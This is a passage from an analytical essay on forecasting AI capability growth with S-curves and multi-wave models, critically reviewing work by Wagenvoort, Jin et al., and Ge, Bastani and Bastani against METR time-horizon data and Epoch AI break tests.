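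The rule is also hard to apply, since knowing that half of the curve is visible requires knowing the ceiling. In Wagenvoort's simulation, a technology at 5% of its true ceiling typically appeared to be at 12% or 13%, and in a quarter of cases at 25% or more. A fit that places AI at its midpoint is therefore weak evidence that the rule applies.

### Correcting the bias by simulation

If the bias is predictable, a forecaster can estimate it and remove it. Wagenvoort does so with a parametric bootstrap, a technique that uses a fitted model to generate artificial data and checks how well the fitting method recovers the known answer. It has four steps:

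1. Fit a curve to the real data. Keep the estimated growth rate and error size, which are usually about right, and note how far ahead the estimated midpoint lies.
2. Generate many artificial series with that growth rate and error size and a known ceiling. Give each as many observations as the real data, end them at different stages and fit them in the same way. For every stage, record the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the true one and the average distance to the estimated midpoint.
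3. Find the stage at which the distance to the midpoint matches that of the real data.
4. Divide the original ceiling by the ratio for that stage, then re-estimate the other parameters with the new ceiling.

If the first fit gives a ceiling of 400 and the ratio at the matching stage is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 1,000. In simulations with 5% of the curve observed, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times that ceiling.

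The correction assumes that the data follow the chosen S-curve without a sudden change of course. It also assumes that the errors keep the same relative size whatever the ceiling, because the artificial series use an arbitrary ceiling. Finally, the estimated growth rate and error size must be close to the true values, which is often not the case with noisy data. When Wagenvoort doubled the errors, the median corrected ceiling was still only 30–80% of the true ceiling for series that had reached 1–5% of it. The shortfall came mainly from poor estimates of the growth rate and error size, since supplying the true values largely removed it.

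Wagenvoort's real examples are well outside the range in which the method works best. The estimated error for solar power is about five times the baseline, a level at which Wagenvoort considers the method unsuitable. On the corrected curve, solar capacity rises from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to 9,035 in 2030. The electric car data had only 15 annual observations, with errors about four times the baseline, and the corrected curve puts electric cars at about 70% of new car sales in 2030, up from roughly 20% in 2024. Wagenvoort presents both as demonstrations of the method. AI series, including METR's, also tend to be short and noisy, so a corrected ceiling for AI would deserve little more confidence than an uncorrected one, although the correction does indicate whether the first estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

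### Slower growth without a ceiling

Correcting the estimate of a ceiling makes sense only if growth is heading for one. Epidemics show how growth can slow without heading for a ceiling. The total number of cases in an outbreak often follows an S-curve, and active infections peak roughly at its midpoint. In the spring of 2020, forecasters badly wanted to predict when that peak would come.

Castro and colleagues modelled a lockdown in which people move in and out of confinement. If confinement is strict enough, infections peak and then fall. If it isn't, infections keep growing exponentially, but at a slower rate, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so forecasters can't tell from the bend whether a peak is coming.

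They fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. It matched the past data well and gave a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak at all. Active cases did peak around 18 April, but this does not count against the forecast, because Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, after the forecast's data ended. Even with data up to three weeks after the peak, the estimated date when active cases would drop below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

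Castro and colleagues still found a wide range of possible futures when they repeated the fit on simulated data without measurement errors, because small differences between plausible parameters lead to forecasts that diverge exponentially. Adding more data points did not always narrow the range.

Logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent growth that slows and then continues at the lower rate, so fitting one to a slowdown tends to produce a ceiling whether or not one exists. If the doubling time of METR's time-horizon series lengthened from four months to eight and stayed there, the time horizon would still grow almost threefold a year, but a logistic curve fitted during the change could show it approaching a limit. Anyone who sees a slowdown in AI should also fit a slower exponential and check whether the S-curve fits better.

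### Dating the midpoint

Rearranging the logistic formula gives the midpoint in terms of the present date t, the present level y, the width and the ceiling:

m = t + w × ln(K/y − 1)

The ceiling appears inside a logarithm, so a large error in the ceiling causes a much smaller error in the midpoint date. Early in the curve, doubling the ceiling delays the midpoint by about one doubling time. In the two-ceiling example, one ceiling is ten times the other, but the midpoints fall after 4.6 and 6.9 periods.

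METR's latest figures can illustrate the calculation, with a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which corresponds to a width of about 5.2 months. If the ceiling were 2,000 hours, about a working year, the midpoint would come about 20 months later, in mid-2028. A ceiling of 20,000 hours would move it to mid-2029. Both ceilings are hypothetical. The growth rate affects the date more than the ceiling does in this example. With the 2,000-hour ceiling, the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025 would move the midpoint to early 2030.

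The estimated midpoint can therefore be fairly stable even when the amount of improvement left is completely uncertain. In this example, fits with midpoints only one year apart imply a 50-fold gain and a 500-fold gain.

A single best-fit date doesn't show how many other dates fit the data almost as well. A more informative method is to fix the ceiling at a series of values, refit the curve each time, and report every midpoint whose curve fits nearly as well as the best one. Early in a technology's growth, this often gives an earliest plausible midpoint but no latest one.

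### Using a limit known from elsewhere

Defenders of S-curves reply that forecasters often know something about the ceiling before they fit the curve. Once the ceiling is fixed, the Fisher–Pry transform reduces the problem to fitting a straight line, and even early data can give a fair estimate of the midpoint.

Research on Brazil's Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016 supports this reply. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But there was evidence about the turning point besides the case counts. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers in Brazil drop sharply from May each year, so the turning point was probably before May 2016. The projected total came closer to the estimate from the full data as the assumed turning point got closer to the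 real one.

Modis considers an S-curve justified when something that can multiply competes for a limited resource. Product sales usually meet this condition, because a country has only so many households. Market shares cannot exceed 100%, and physics caps the efficiency of an engine or a solar cell of a given design. But some of these limits can move. New appliances raised household demand for electricity, and a new type of solar cell can have a higher maximum efficiency.

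Policy targets are a much weaker basis for a ceiling. According to Wagenvoort, Ye and colleagues used government targets and resource assessments to constrain the ceilings in their renewable energy forecast, and found that the world could not triple its renewable capacity by 2030. Wagenvoort's corrected solar curve, which has no such constraint, implies that the world will slightly exceed that goal even if other renewables stop growing. Both forecasts depend heavily on the choice of ceiling.

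For AI, whether there is an outside limit depends on the measure. Adoption cannot exceed 100% of firms, although the ceiling may be lower because some firms may never have a use for AI. A limit on capability is harder to set. Chess programs kept improving long after they had overtaken the best players, so expert human performance may not be the ceiling, even on tasks where people write both the questions and the answers.

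Limits on electricity, chips and money are more promising because engineers and economists can estimate them without looking at AI's performance, but they are hard to convert into a limit on capability. Suppose these constraints allowed computing power for training to grow another 10,000-fold and no further. Error would fall 100-fold if it is proportional to computing power raised to −0.5, but only 2.5-fold if the exponent is −0.1. If task length is inversely proportional to the error rate on each step, the ceiling on the time horizon would be 100 times its present level in the first case and 2.5 times in the second. Better algorithms would raise both figures.

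Language models have one theoretical limit. Text is partly unpredictable, so their error in predicting it can never fall to zero. But researchers estimate this minimum error by fitting curves to performance data from existing models, so the estimate isn't independent of that data. They also have no agreed way to convert it into the length or value of the tasks a model can complete. A limit on capability would count as independent if someone could derive it without relying on a bend in the performance data and express it in the units of the forecast.

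Until someone finds such a limit, the ceiling for AI capability is best treated as a range. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible ceiling (the prior) and update it with data. Early in a curve, the data change the prior very little, so the forecast mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions. Wagenvoort recommends acknowledging this uncertainty when reasonable changes to the prior dramatically alter the forecast.

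The doubling time of a logistic curve can only lengthen, whatever its ceiling, but the doubling time of METR's time horizons has shortened in recent years. A program fitting a logistic curve to such data will tend to set the ceiling at the highest value allowed. The same data could be the first half of an S-curve if they are plotted as an ability score that rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, because an S-curve gains more points each year until its midpoint. A forecaster who fits the time horizons in hours needs another explanation for the acceleration, such as a second wave that began before the first had levelled off.

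## Modelling several overlapping waves of AI

A forecaster who thinks AI has had more than one wave needs a rule for combining them, usually adding or multiplying S-curves. Both rules can fit the same history, and under both, the long-run forecast depends on whether another wave will come.

### Adding and multiplying S-curves

If waves add, the total is:

y(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

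Each wave i has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ, and a₀ is the starting level. A new wave contributes the same amount however high the earlier ones went. The curve looks like a staircase when the midpoints are far apart compared with the widths, and more like a ramp when the waves overlap.

If waves multiply, the formula becomes:

y(t) = y₀ × Π (1 + gᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)))

A completed wave multiplies the previous level by 1 + gᵢ. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the staircase now appears on a logarithmic chart.

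The table follows three waves with midpoints in years 5, 15 and 25 and widths of one year.

| Year | Added, each worth 100 | Multiplied, each a tenfold gain | Added to 1, worth 9, 90 and 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 105 | 105 |
| 30 | 299 | 994 | 994 |

The last two columns are practically identical because adding 90 to 10 gives the same result as multiplying 10 by ten. They would differ if the waves overlapped more, since under multiplication a late improvement in the old technique also raises the value of the new one. A single series of past values therefore rarely shows which rule is right. Asking how the techniques work together helps more. If a chip is twice as fast and its program needs half as many steps, the program finishes in a quarter of the time, so those gains multiply, whereas counts of products or papers add.

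When waves multiply together, their product can look exponential as long as new waves keep arriving. If each wave multiplies the total by G and a new one starts every s years, the long-run growth rate is ln(G)/s a year. For example, a tenfold wave every ten years gives about 26% annual growth. The widths of the waves affect only how bumpy the growth is. Once new waves stop arriving, growth ends within a few widths of the last wave's midpoint, and earlier data may show no sign that this is about to happen.

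### Kurzweil's stacked S-curves

The best-known advocate of this idea is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, who set it out in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil plotted how the amount of computation a thousand dollars could buy changed over the twentieth century. Five technologies had supplied it in turn: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's account, each followed its own S-curve, but as one neared its limits, engineers had a stronger reason to develop the next, and the overall trend stayed exponential or faster.

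The arithmetic works only if successors arrive roughly on time and each brings a proportional gain about as large as the last. Computing met both conditions for a century, but other technologies have not. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) gives the airspeed record as an example. Three or four generations of engine, from propellers to jets, each raised the record until it reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. It stayed there because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. AI companies have strong reasons to pay for a successor to their present methods, but that does not guarantee that one exists.

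### Added waves: counting AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the additive model to AI's whole history. Their main data are running totals of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, taken from the statistics website Our World in Data. Fitting three logistic curves at once gave these results:

| Wave | Midpoint | Width (years) | Ceiling (systems) |
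|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 2.3 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 7.3 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 4.3 | 1,665 |

On the fitted curve, new systems appear fastest in 2024, at about 96 a year. The rate falls below 30 a year by 2035 and to about 10 by 2040, when the third wave has reached 97% of its ceiling. Jin and colleagues conclude that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts a new one. They expect a fourth wave to emerge eventually, probably before the third has finished, but their model does not include one.

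The forecast is a count, so it gives little information about what the systems will be able to do. If training costs rise until only a few companies can afford to build leading models, the total will level off no matter how quickly those models improve.

The fitted waves also match the usual history of AI poorly. Jin and colleagues chose three waves because interest in AI has peaked three times, but the second curve grows fastest in 1993, shortly after the slump that historians place around 1990. Researchers evidently kept building systems while investors and journalists lost interest.

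The forecast depends most on the third wave's ceiling, but the data end before that wave's midpoint, at about 42% of the estimated ceiling. Jin and colleagues' own results show how loosely the data constrain this estimate. They fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. Without the small constant a₀, those three curves add up to about 768 systems in 2023, almost the same as the 772 on the curve for the total. By 2040, however, they add up to about 1,250, while the curve for the total reaches 1,700. The same systems therefore imply either 480 or 930 more after 2023, depending on how they are grouped. All three groups pass their midpoints by 2023, so the growth of their sum is already slowing while the growth of the curve for the total is still speeding up.

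The three-wave model fits the past extremely well, with an R² of 0.9996, but running totals rise smoothly by construction, which makes a high R² easy to get. Even a plain exponential scores 0.945. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a more useful comparison because it rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The three-wave model scores 168.6 and a single logistic curve 371, so one wave is clearly not enough. But the log-periodic power law, a formula developed to describe financial bubbles, scores 168.9, a negligible difference from the three-wave model. In its usual form, growth accelerates towards a critical date, with ever faster oscillations. Two models that fit almost equally well can therefore predict very different futures. The three-wave model does have a much smaller average percentage error than the power law, 3% compared with 15%,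 but early years with few systems weigh heavily in that average, and a close fit to those years is little guide to the 2030s.

Jin and colleagues put 95% intervals around their forecast, but their formula resembles the one for the mean value of a fitted straight line. With their reported residual error, it gives a margin of about two systems either side of 1,700 in 2040. This margin leaves out uncertainty about the ceiling, which is several hundred systems in the separate curves, and assumes that no fourth wave will arrive.

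As a cross-check, Jin and colleagues fitted one logistic curve to the running total of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. Its midpoint also falls around 2024, and it levels off around 2035 to 2040. This is weaker support than it appears, because counts of papers and of notable systems both reflect research activity during the same boom, and both series stop in the same year. The midpoints for individual fields range from 2019 for data structures and algorithms to 2027 for human-computer interaction. Jin and colleagues also fitted logistic curves to internet users and to the number of transistors on a graphics chip, and both curves approach saturation after 2035. But companies can add computing power by buying more chips, so a limit on each chip would not by itself limit training.

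Jin and colleagues say their result refutes the kind of exponential growth Kurzweil predicted. It is evidence against a single smooth exponential, but Kurzweil claimed that successive S-curves add up to rapid growth. The fitted ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 are consistent with that claim, since each wave is far larger than the last. The two sides actually disagree about whether a fourth wave will come in time, and data on the three earlier waves are not enough to tell.

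### Multiplied waves: base ability and reasoning

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) models capability directly. It reanalyses METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had found exponential growth and placed the midpoint of any logistic curve far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025.

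They then proposed an explanation with two waves:

horizon = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

B stands for base ability, which a model gains mainly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. R stands for reasoning, the further training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, and is zero for models without that training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution, and B and R each follow a logistic curve. Ge and colleagues multiply B and R because reasoning greatly improves a strong base model but is useless without one.

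According to Ge and colleagues, base ability grew exponentially while companies increased data and model size, then slowed when further increases became too expensive. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, began a second wave, in reasoning, that kept the overall trend going. The fitted midpoint was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Their two-wave curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, after which progress would level off unless a comparable breakthrough followed.

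They also prove a theorem about the product of k logistic curves with the same width and evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially before the first midpoint. Between the first and last midpoints, it keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. After the last midpoint, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The growth rates explain why. With time measured in units of the shared width, each curve adds about 1 to the product's growth rate until its midpoint and almost nothing afterwards. For three waves with midpoints at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3 at the start, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and close to zero by time 16. The product levels off because the theorem allows only k waves, which does not show that AI will run out of them. Ge and colleagues say the plateau depends on there being no further breakthrough.

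The theorem also covers a somewhat different case from the model they fitted, because it has every wave contributing to growth from the beginning, so growth can only slow down. In the fitted model, the factor 1 + γ₂R stays near 1 until reasoning takes off, so the second wave can speed growth up. Only the fitted model could produce the shortening doubling times that METR has reported.

### How strong the fit was

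Ge and colleagues compared five models by their mean squared error on the horizons. The last column converts each figure into a typical error, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
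| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The ranking mostly reflects how each curve was fitted, though it appears to favour S-curves. Ge and colleagues chose the single logistic curve to minimise exactly the error in the table, but fitted the three base-and-reasoning models to successes and failures on individual tasks. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models more weight. The fully exponential version in the bottom row has an error of 2,875, but setting γ₂ close to zero turns it into an ordinary exponential like METR's, which has an error of 340. The larger error must therefore come from the fitting criterion and not from exponential growth itself.

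Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They add that they tested every forecasting model on the same data used to fit it, and that their own models have more parameters. Their two-wave growth curve has six parameters, fitted to data on 15 AI models, while METR's exponential has two.

The last model in the list from before the reasoning era is a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and nearly all the later ones use reasoning. The estimated midpoint for base ability falls a month after that release, so the data contain almost no direct observations of base ability slowing down. The estimated slowdown comes from the assumed shape of the two curves.

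Part of the reasoning wave may also come from METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons grow unusually easily between 2 and 30 minutes. The leading AI models crossed most of that range in 2023 and 2024, shortly before and during the arrival of reasoning. A wave model fitted to the unadjusted horizons could attribute some of that easy growth to a new technique.

### The forecast and later measurements

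The single curve reaches its midpoint on 6 June 2025, which implies a ceiling of twice the horizon on that date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's measurements from around then. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. The fitted curve misses the data by about five minutes on average, so its value on 6 June was probably close to these two measurements. Doubling them puts the ceiling between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

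The next table compares later horizons with the higher of those figures. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The estimate for GPT-5.2 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The others are the METR figures given earlier.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | Multiple of a ceiling of 3 h 40 min |
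|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 h | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | at least 4.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 h | about 11 |

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December 2025, with an estimated horizon above the ceiling of the single-curve forecast. Ge and colleagues published that forecast seven weeks later, but their data stop in November. One estimate above the ceiling would not refute the forecast, because estimates of horizons of several hours are imprecise. The later figures also come from different task suites, which METR (2026) described in January as a slight change in the quantity being estimated. That revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling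 by the same proportion puts it at about 5 hours 40 minutes, just inside the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is nearly three times the raised ceiling and GPT-6 Astra's is about seven times, differences too large for the change of tasks to plausibly explain.

The two-wave model did better, but its forecast was also too low. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 7 hours in early July 2026, when the two-wave curve starts to fall behind the exponential. Reasoning would then be about halfway to its ceiling and base ability well past its midpoint, so the combined ceiling would probably be around 15 hours, or a little over 20 after the same 55% adjustment. These ceilings are a rough reconstruction, but the horizon measured in November was about twice the higher one.

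Exponential forecasts were too low as well. Continuing the seven-month trend from GPT-5 would have given 10 or 11 hours by November. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the leading horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The result is near the top of that range. Extrapolating the trend produced a smaller error than either of Ge and colleagues' S-curves, mainly because growth sped up, whereas all of these forecasts had it staying steady or slowing down.

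The forecast of a plateau was about METR's test tasks, so Naam's evidence of much shorter horizons on work inside AI companies is not a defence of it.

### Alexander's criticism and the authors' position

In his May article, Alexander gave Ge and colleagues' forecast first place in a mock hall of fame for S-curves that forecasters predicted too early. Runners-up included repeated predictions that solar power installations would stop accelerating and that falling birth rates would stabilise. Alexander noted that the next AI model released after the Wharton team's analysis was already well above their curve. Every exponential must end, but that is no reason to expect it to end just when someone fits a curve to it.

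Alexander proposes modelling whatever drives the trend. An epidemiologist can forecast the end of an outbreak from how fast the disease spreads and how many people remain susceptible. Someone forecasting a plateau in AI should likewise explain what will happen to data centre construction and how fast algorithms will improve. Alexander thinks anyone who treats AI as a black box should assume by default that the trend will last about as long again as it already has.

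Ge and colleagues made a more modest claim than this criticism suggests. Their stated aim was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that new data should decide between the models. They were right about the fragility, since several curves fit the data up to November 2025 but implied very different futures. But they also wrote that the data did not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and that growth was plateauing or possibly linear. METR's results contradicted these claims within months.

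A later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the midpoint has already passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. It does not address the longer horizons measured since the first version, which leaves Alexander's main objection unanswered.

### Whether base ability levelled off

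Splitting progress into base ability and reasoning may still be right, even though the forecast failed. Companies have since published data that help to test the idea directly. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. It therefore tracks base ability without the contribution from reasoning.

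*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so there was a large second component besides pretraining.

The claim that base ability had reached a plateau has held up less well. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss measurements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using these measurements to compare developers. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The slow early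 decline is compatible with Ge and colleagues' account of the period up to 2025, but progress sped up within weeks of their paper instead of levelling off.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then within a few months applied the research and spare computing power it had accumulated. If so, the measurements show one company catching up, and the fast pace may not last. Either way, the episode reveals a weakness in the two-wave model. Ge and colleagues assumed that a component that had slowed would keep slowing, but a company can return to an old technique once it has more money or better ideas. When the effects of components multiply, improving the old technique also increases the value of everything built on it.

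### Choosing the number of waves

Adding waves always improves the fit, since each one brings three more parameters. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for when to stop, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC). In its simplest form, AIC equals N ln(MSE) + 2k, where N is the number of observations, MSE the mean squared error and k the number of parameters. Each new wave raises the penalty term, 2k, by 6. With Jin and colleagues' 60 observations, a new wave must cut the mean squared error by about 10% to lower the AIC. With the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used, it must cut the error by a third. The standard small-sample correction raises the required cut for those 15 models to about 60% when going from one logistic curve to two.

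These thresholds assume independent errors, but the errors in running totals are not independent, because one unusually productive year raises every later total. Fitting the number of new systems each year avoids most of this problem. The yearly figures look noisier, but they give a more accurate idea of how much can be inferred from the data.

AIC can help a forecaster choose how many waves to fit to past data, but it can't predict future waves. On Jin and colleagues' curves, the third wave accounted for only about 18 of the roughly 86 systems produced by 2005. A forecaster at the time could easily have attributed those 18 to a slightly larger second wave. The third wave's fitted ceiling is about 20 times that of the first two waves combined.

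Separate evidence for each wave is a better safeguard than any statistical penalty. Forecasters can estimate the curve for base ability from pretraining loss, and the curve for reasoning from tests of the same base model before and after reasoning training. They then don't have to infer both curves from a single series of horizons. Forecasters should also name the techniques behind the waves in advance. Otherwise, if a two-wave forecast proves too low, they can add a third wave afterwards and call the model a success.

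Where such measurements are missing, some forecasters set the parameters by judgement. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, describes firms' adoption of AI as three successive logistic waves, each with its own steepness and midpoint, which a forecaster can update as evidence arrives. Barr makes the third wave 30% less steep than the second because tests had found that AI agents could do only limited work on their own. Setting the parameters this way keeps the assumptions visible, but the timing of the third wave is one of those assumptions rather than a finding.

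Models with different numbers of waves will often fit the data about equally well. The forecaster can then keep all of them and report the range of their forecasts. For Jin and colleagues, that range would have to include the forecast from the financial-bubble formula as well as the one from the staircase.

The forecast also needs an explicit probability that another wave will begin. Both teams left this out, which amounts to setting it at zero. If waves start at random, with the average gaps calculated earlier from the history of AI, an average gap of 28 years gives a 30% chance of a new wave within ten years, and a gap of 15 years gives 49%. Both figures rest on very few cases, but either is large enough to change a forecast that AI will level off by 2040.

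## Telling a new wave from a temporary jump

A forecaster who allows for another wave also has to recognise it when it begins. Faster progress on a chart may mean that a new technique has started its own S-curve. It may also come from a one-off gain or from a company catching up after a delay, in which case the old pace will return. These three causes can look alike for the first year or so.

### How one technique replaces another

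Richard Foster, a management consultant, described the usual pattern in *Innovation* (1986). He plotted a technique's performance against the effort firms had put into improving it, not against time. As a technique nears its limit, each further gain takes more effort. A rival technique often performs worse at first, so established firms see little reason to adopt it. But it is still early on its own curve, where the same effort produces a larger improvement, and it eventually overtakes the older one. Makers of tyre cord, for example, went from cotton to rayon, then to nylon and polyester.

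Plotting progress against time instead of research spending can hide how close a technique is to its limit. A technique near its limit can still improve steadily if research spending doubles every year, and progress can stall on a technique with plenty of room to improve if a company cuts its spending.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), the Harvard business scholar Clayton Christensen found stalls of this sort in the heads that read and write data in disk drives. Many manufacturers thought the older ferrite heads were near their limit and moved to thin-film heads. Hitachi and Fujitsu worked on ferrite for longer and got far more out of it than the firms that switched earlier, so the curve flattened at different heights in different firms. Christensen suggested that forecasting a limit can cause the slowdown, because a firm that expects one moves its engineers elsewhere.

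*The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) describes newcomers that started out worse than established products. In 1981, a typical 5.25-inch disk drive held 10 megabytes at about $200 per megabyte, while an 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes at about $50 per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no use for the smaller drive, but it was light and compact enough for desktop computers. It improved in that market until it could serve minicomputers as well. Anyone tracking only capacity and price per megabyte would have dismissed it.

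Together, these cases suggest several signs of a new wave:

- The old technique yields less for each unit of money or computing power, and it does so at several companies.
- The new technique improves faster for the same effort, even if it starts from a lower level.
- It already has users who care little about the old technique's strengths.
- Other companies that adopt it make similar gains.
- The gains continue after the first product.

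Reasoning models did not start out weaker than existing models. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, scored 136.6 on the Capabilities Index in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, compared with 130.0 for the best earlier model. Reasoning training improves a base model rather than replacing it, much as a better head improves an existing disk drive. Christensen found that established firms usually handled new components of that kind well. A forecaster waiting for a weak newcomer from outside the industry would have missed the change.

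### Testing for a break

The standard statistical test asks whether a line with a bend fits much better than a straight one:

y(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, b is its growth rate before the date τ, and b + c is the rate afterwards. The test has four steps:

1. Fit a single straight line and record the sum of squared errors.
2. Fit the bent line for many possible values of τ, leaving out dates near either end, where two or three points could create a break.
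3. Keep the date with the smallest errors.
4. Generate artificial series from the single line with the same scatter, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds an improvement as large as the real one.

The last step is to correct for having tested many possible dates for a change. If twenty tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but the usual threshold is still far too lenient. The econometrician Donald Andrews published corrected thresholds in 1993. When one coefficient may change at an unknown date in the middle 70% of the data, the 5% threshold for the test statistic rises from 3.8 to nearly 9.

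Epoch AI ran a test of this type on the 17 models that had set a new record on its index, out of 149 from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. The bent line had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the straight line, which makes it 13.5 times as well supported. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples. The 90% interval for the ratio of growth rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

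This evidence is weaker than the ratio of 13.5 suggests, because AIC treats the break date as an ordinary parameter. The standard correction for small samples alone cuts the ratio to about 4. On Andrews's scale, the improvement in fit is about 9.2, barely above his threshold. His threshold was for a slightly different kind of break, but the 17 data points clearly provide only moderate support.

### Three patterns that look alike

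Suppose a score had been rising by 10 points a year and stood at 100 when something changed. In the table, the jump adds 5 points at once and doesn't change the growth rate. The steeper slope doubles the growth rate permanently. The catch-up doubles it for one year, until the company has made up the 10 points it had fallen behind.

| Years since the change | Jump | Steeper slope | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
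| 0.25 | 107.5 | 105 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 112.5 | 115 | 115 |
| 1 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 125 | 140 | 130 |

The jump starts 5 points ahead of the steeper slope, but from the third month to the ninth the two are within 2.5 points of each other. The 90% interval around a recent score on Epoch's index extends about 3 points either way, so scores from three or four models released in those months could not distinguish them. The catch-up matches the steeper slope exactly until the lost progress has been made up, so no statistical test can distinguish those two during that year, and the forecaster has to look for evidence of the delay itself.

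The test also needs a term for a jump. The formula above forces the two lines to meet, so a sudden gain will show up as a change of slope, usually with the wrong date.

### The 2024 break and reasoning models

Epoch AI's April 2026 report allowed for both a jump and a change of slope. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, using only early data, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then added one observation and repeated the test. On three measures (the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

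Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it did so suddenly. The speed-up did not appear on the fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on this setting in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

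In Epoch's September data, growth was 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for the others. These two trend lines also explain why the 17-point test's 90% interval for the break date ended on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the first reasoning model came out. The lines were 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini was released, and they cross 4.7/(14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to reach the upper line. So if reasoning models caused a jump and a steeper slope in September, we would expect a fitted date in April.

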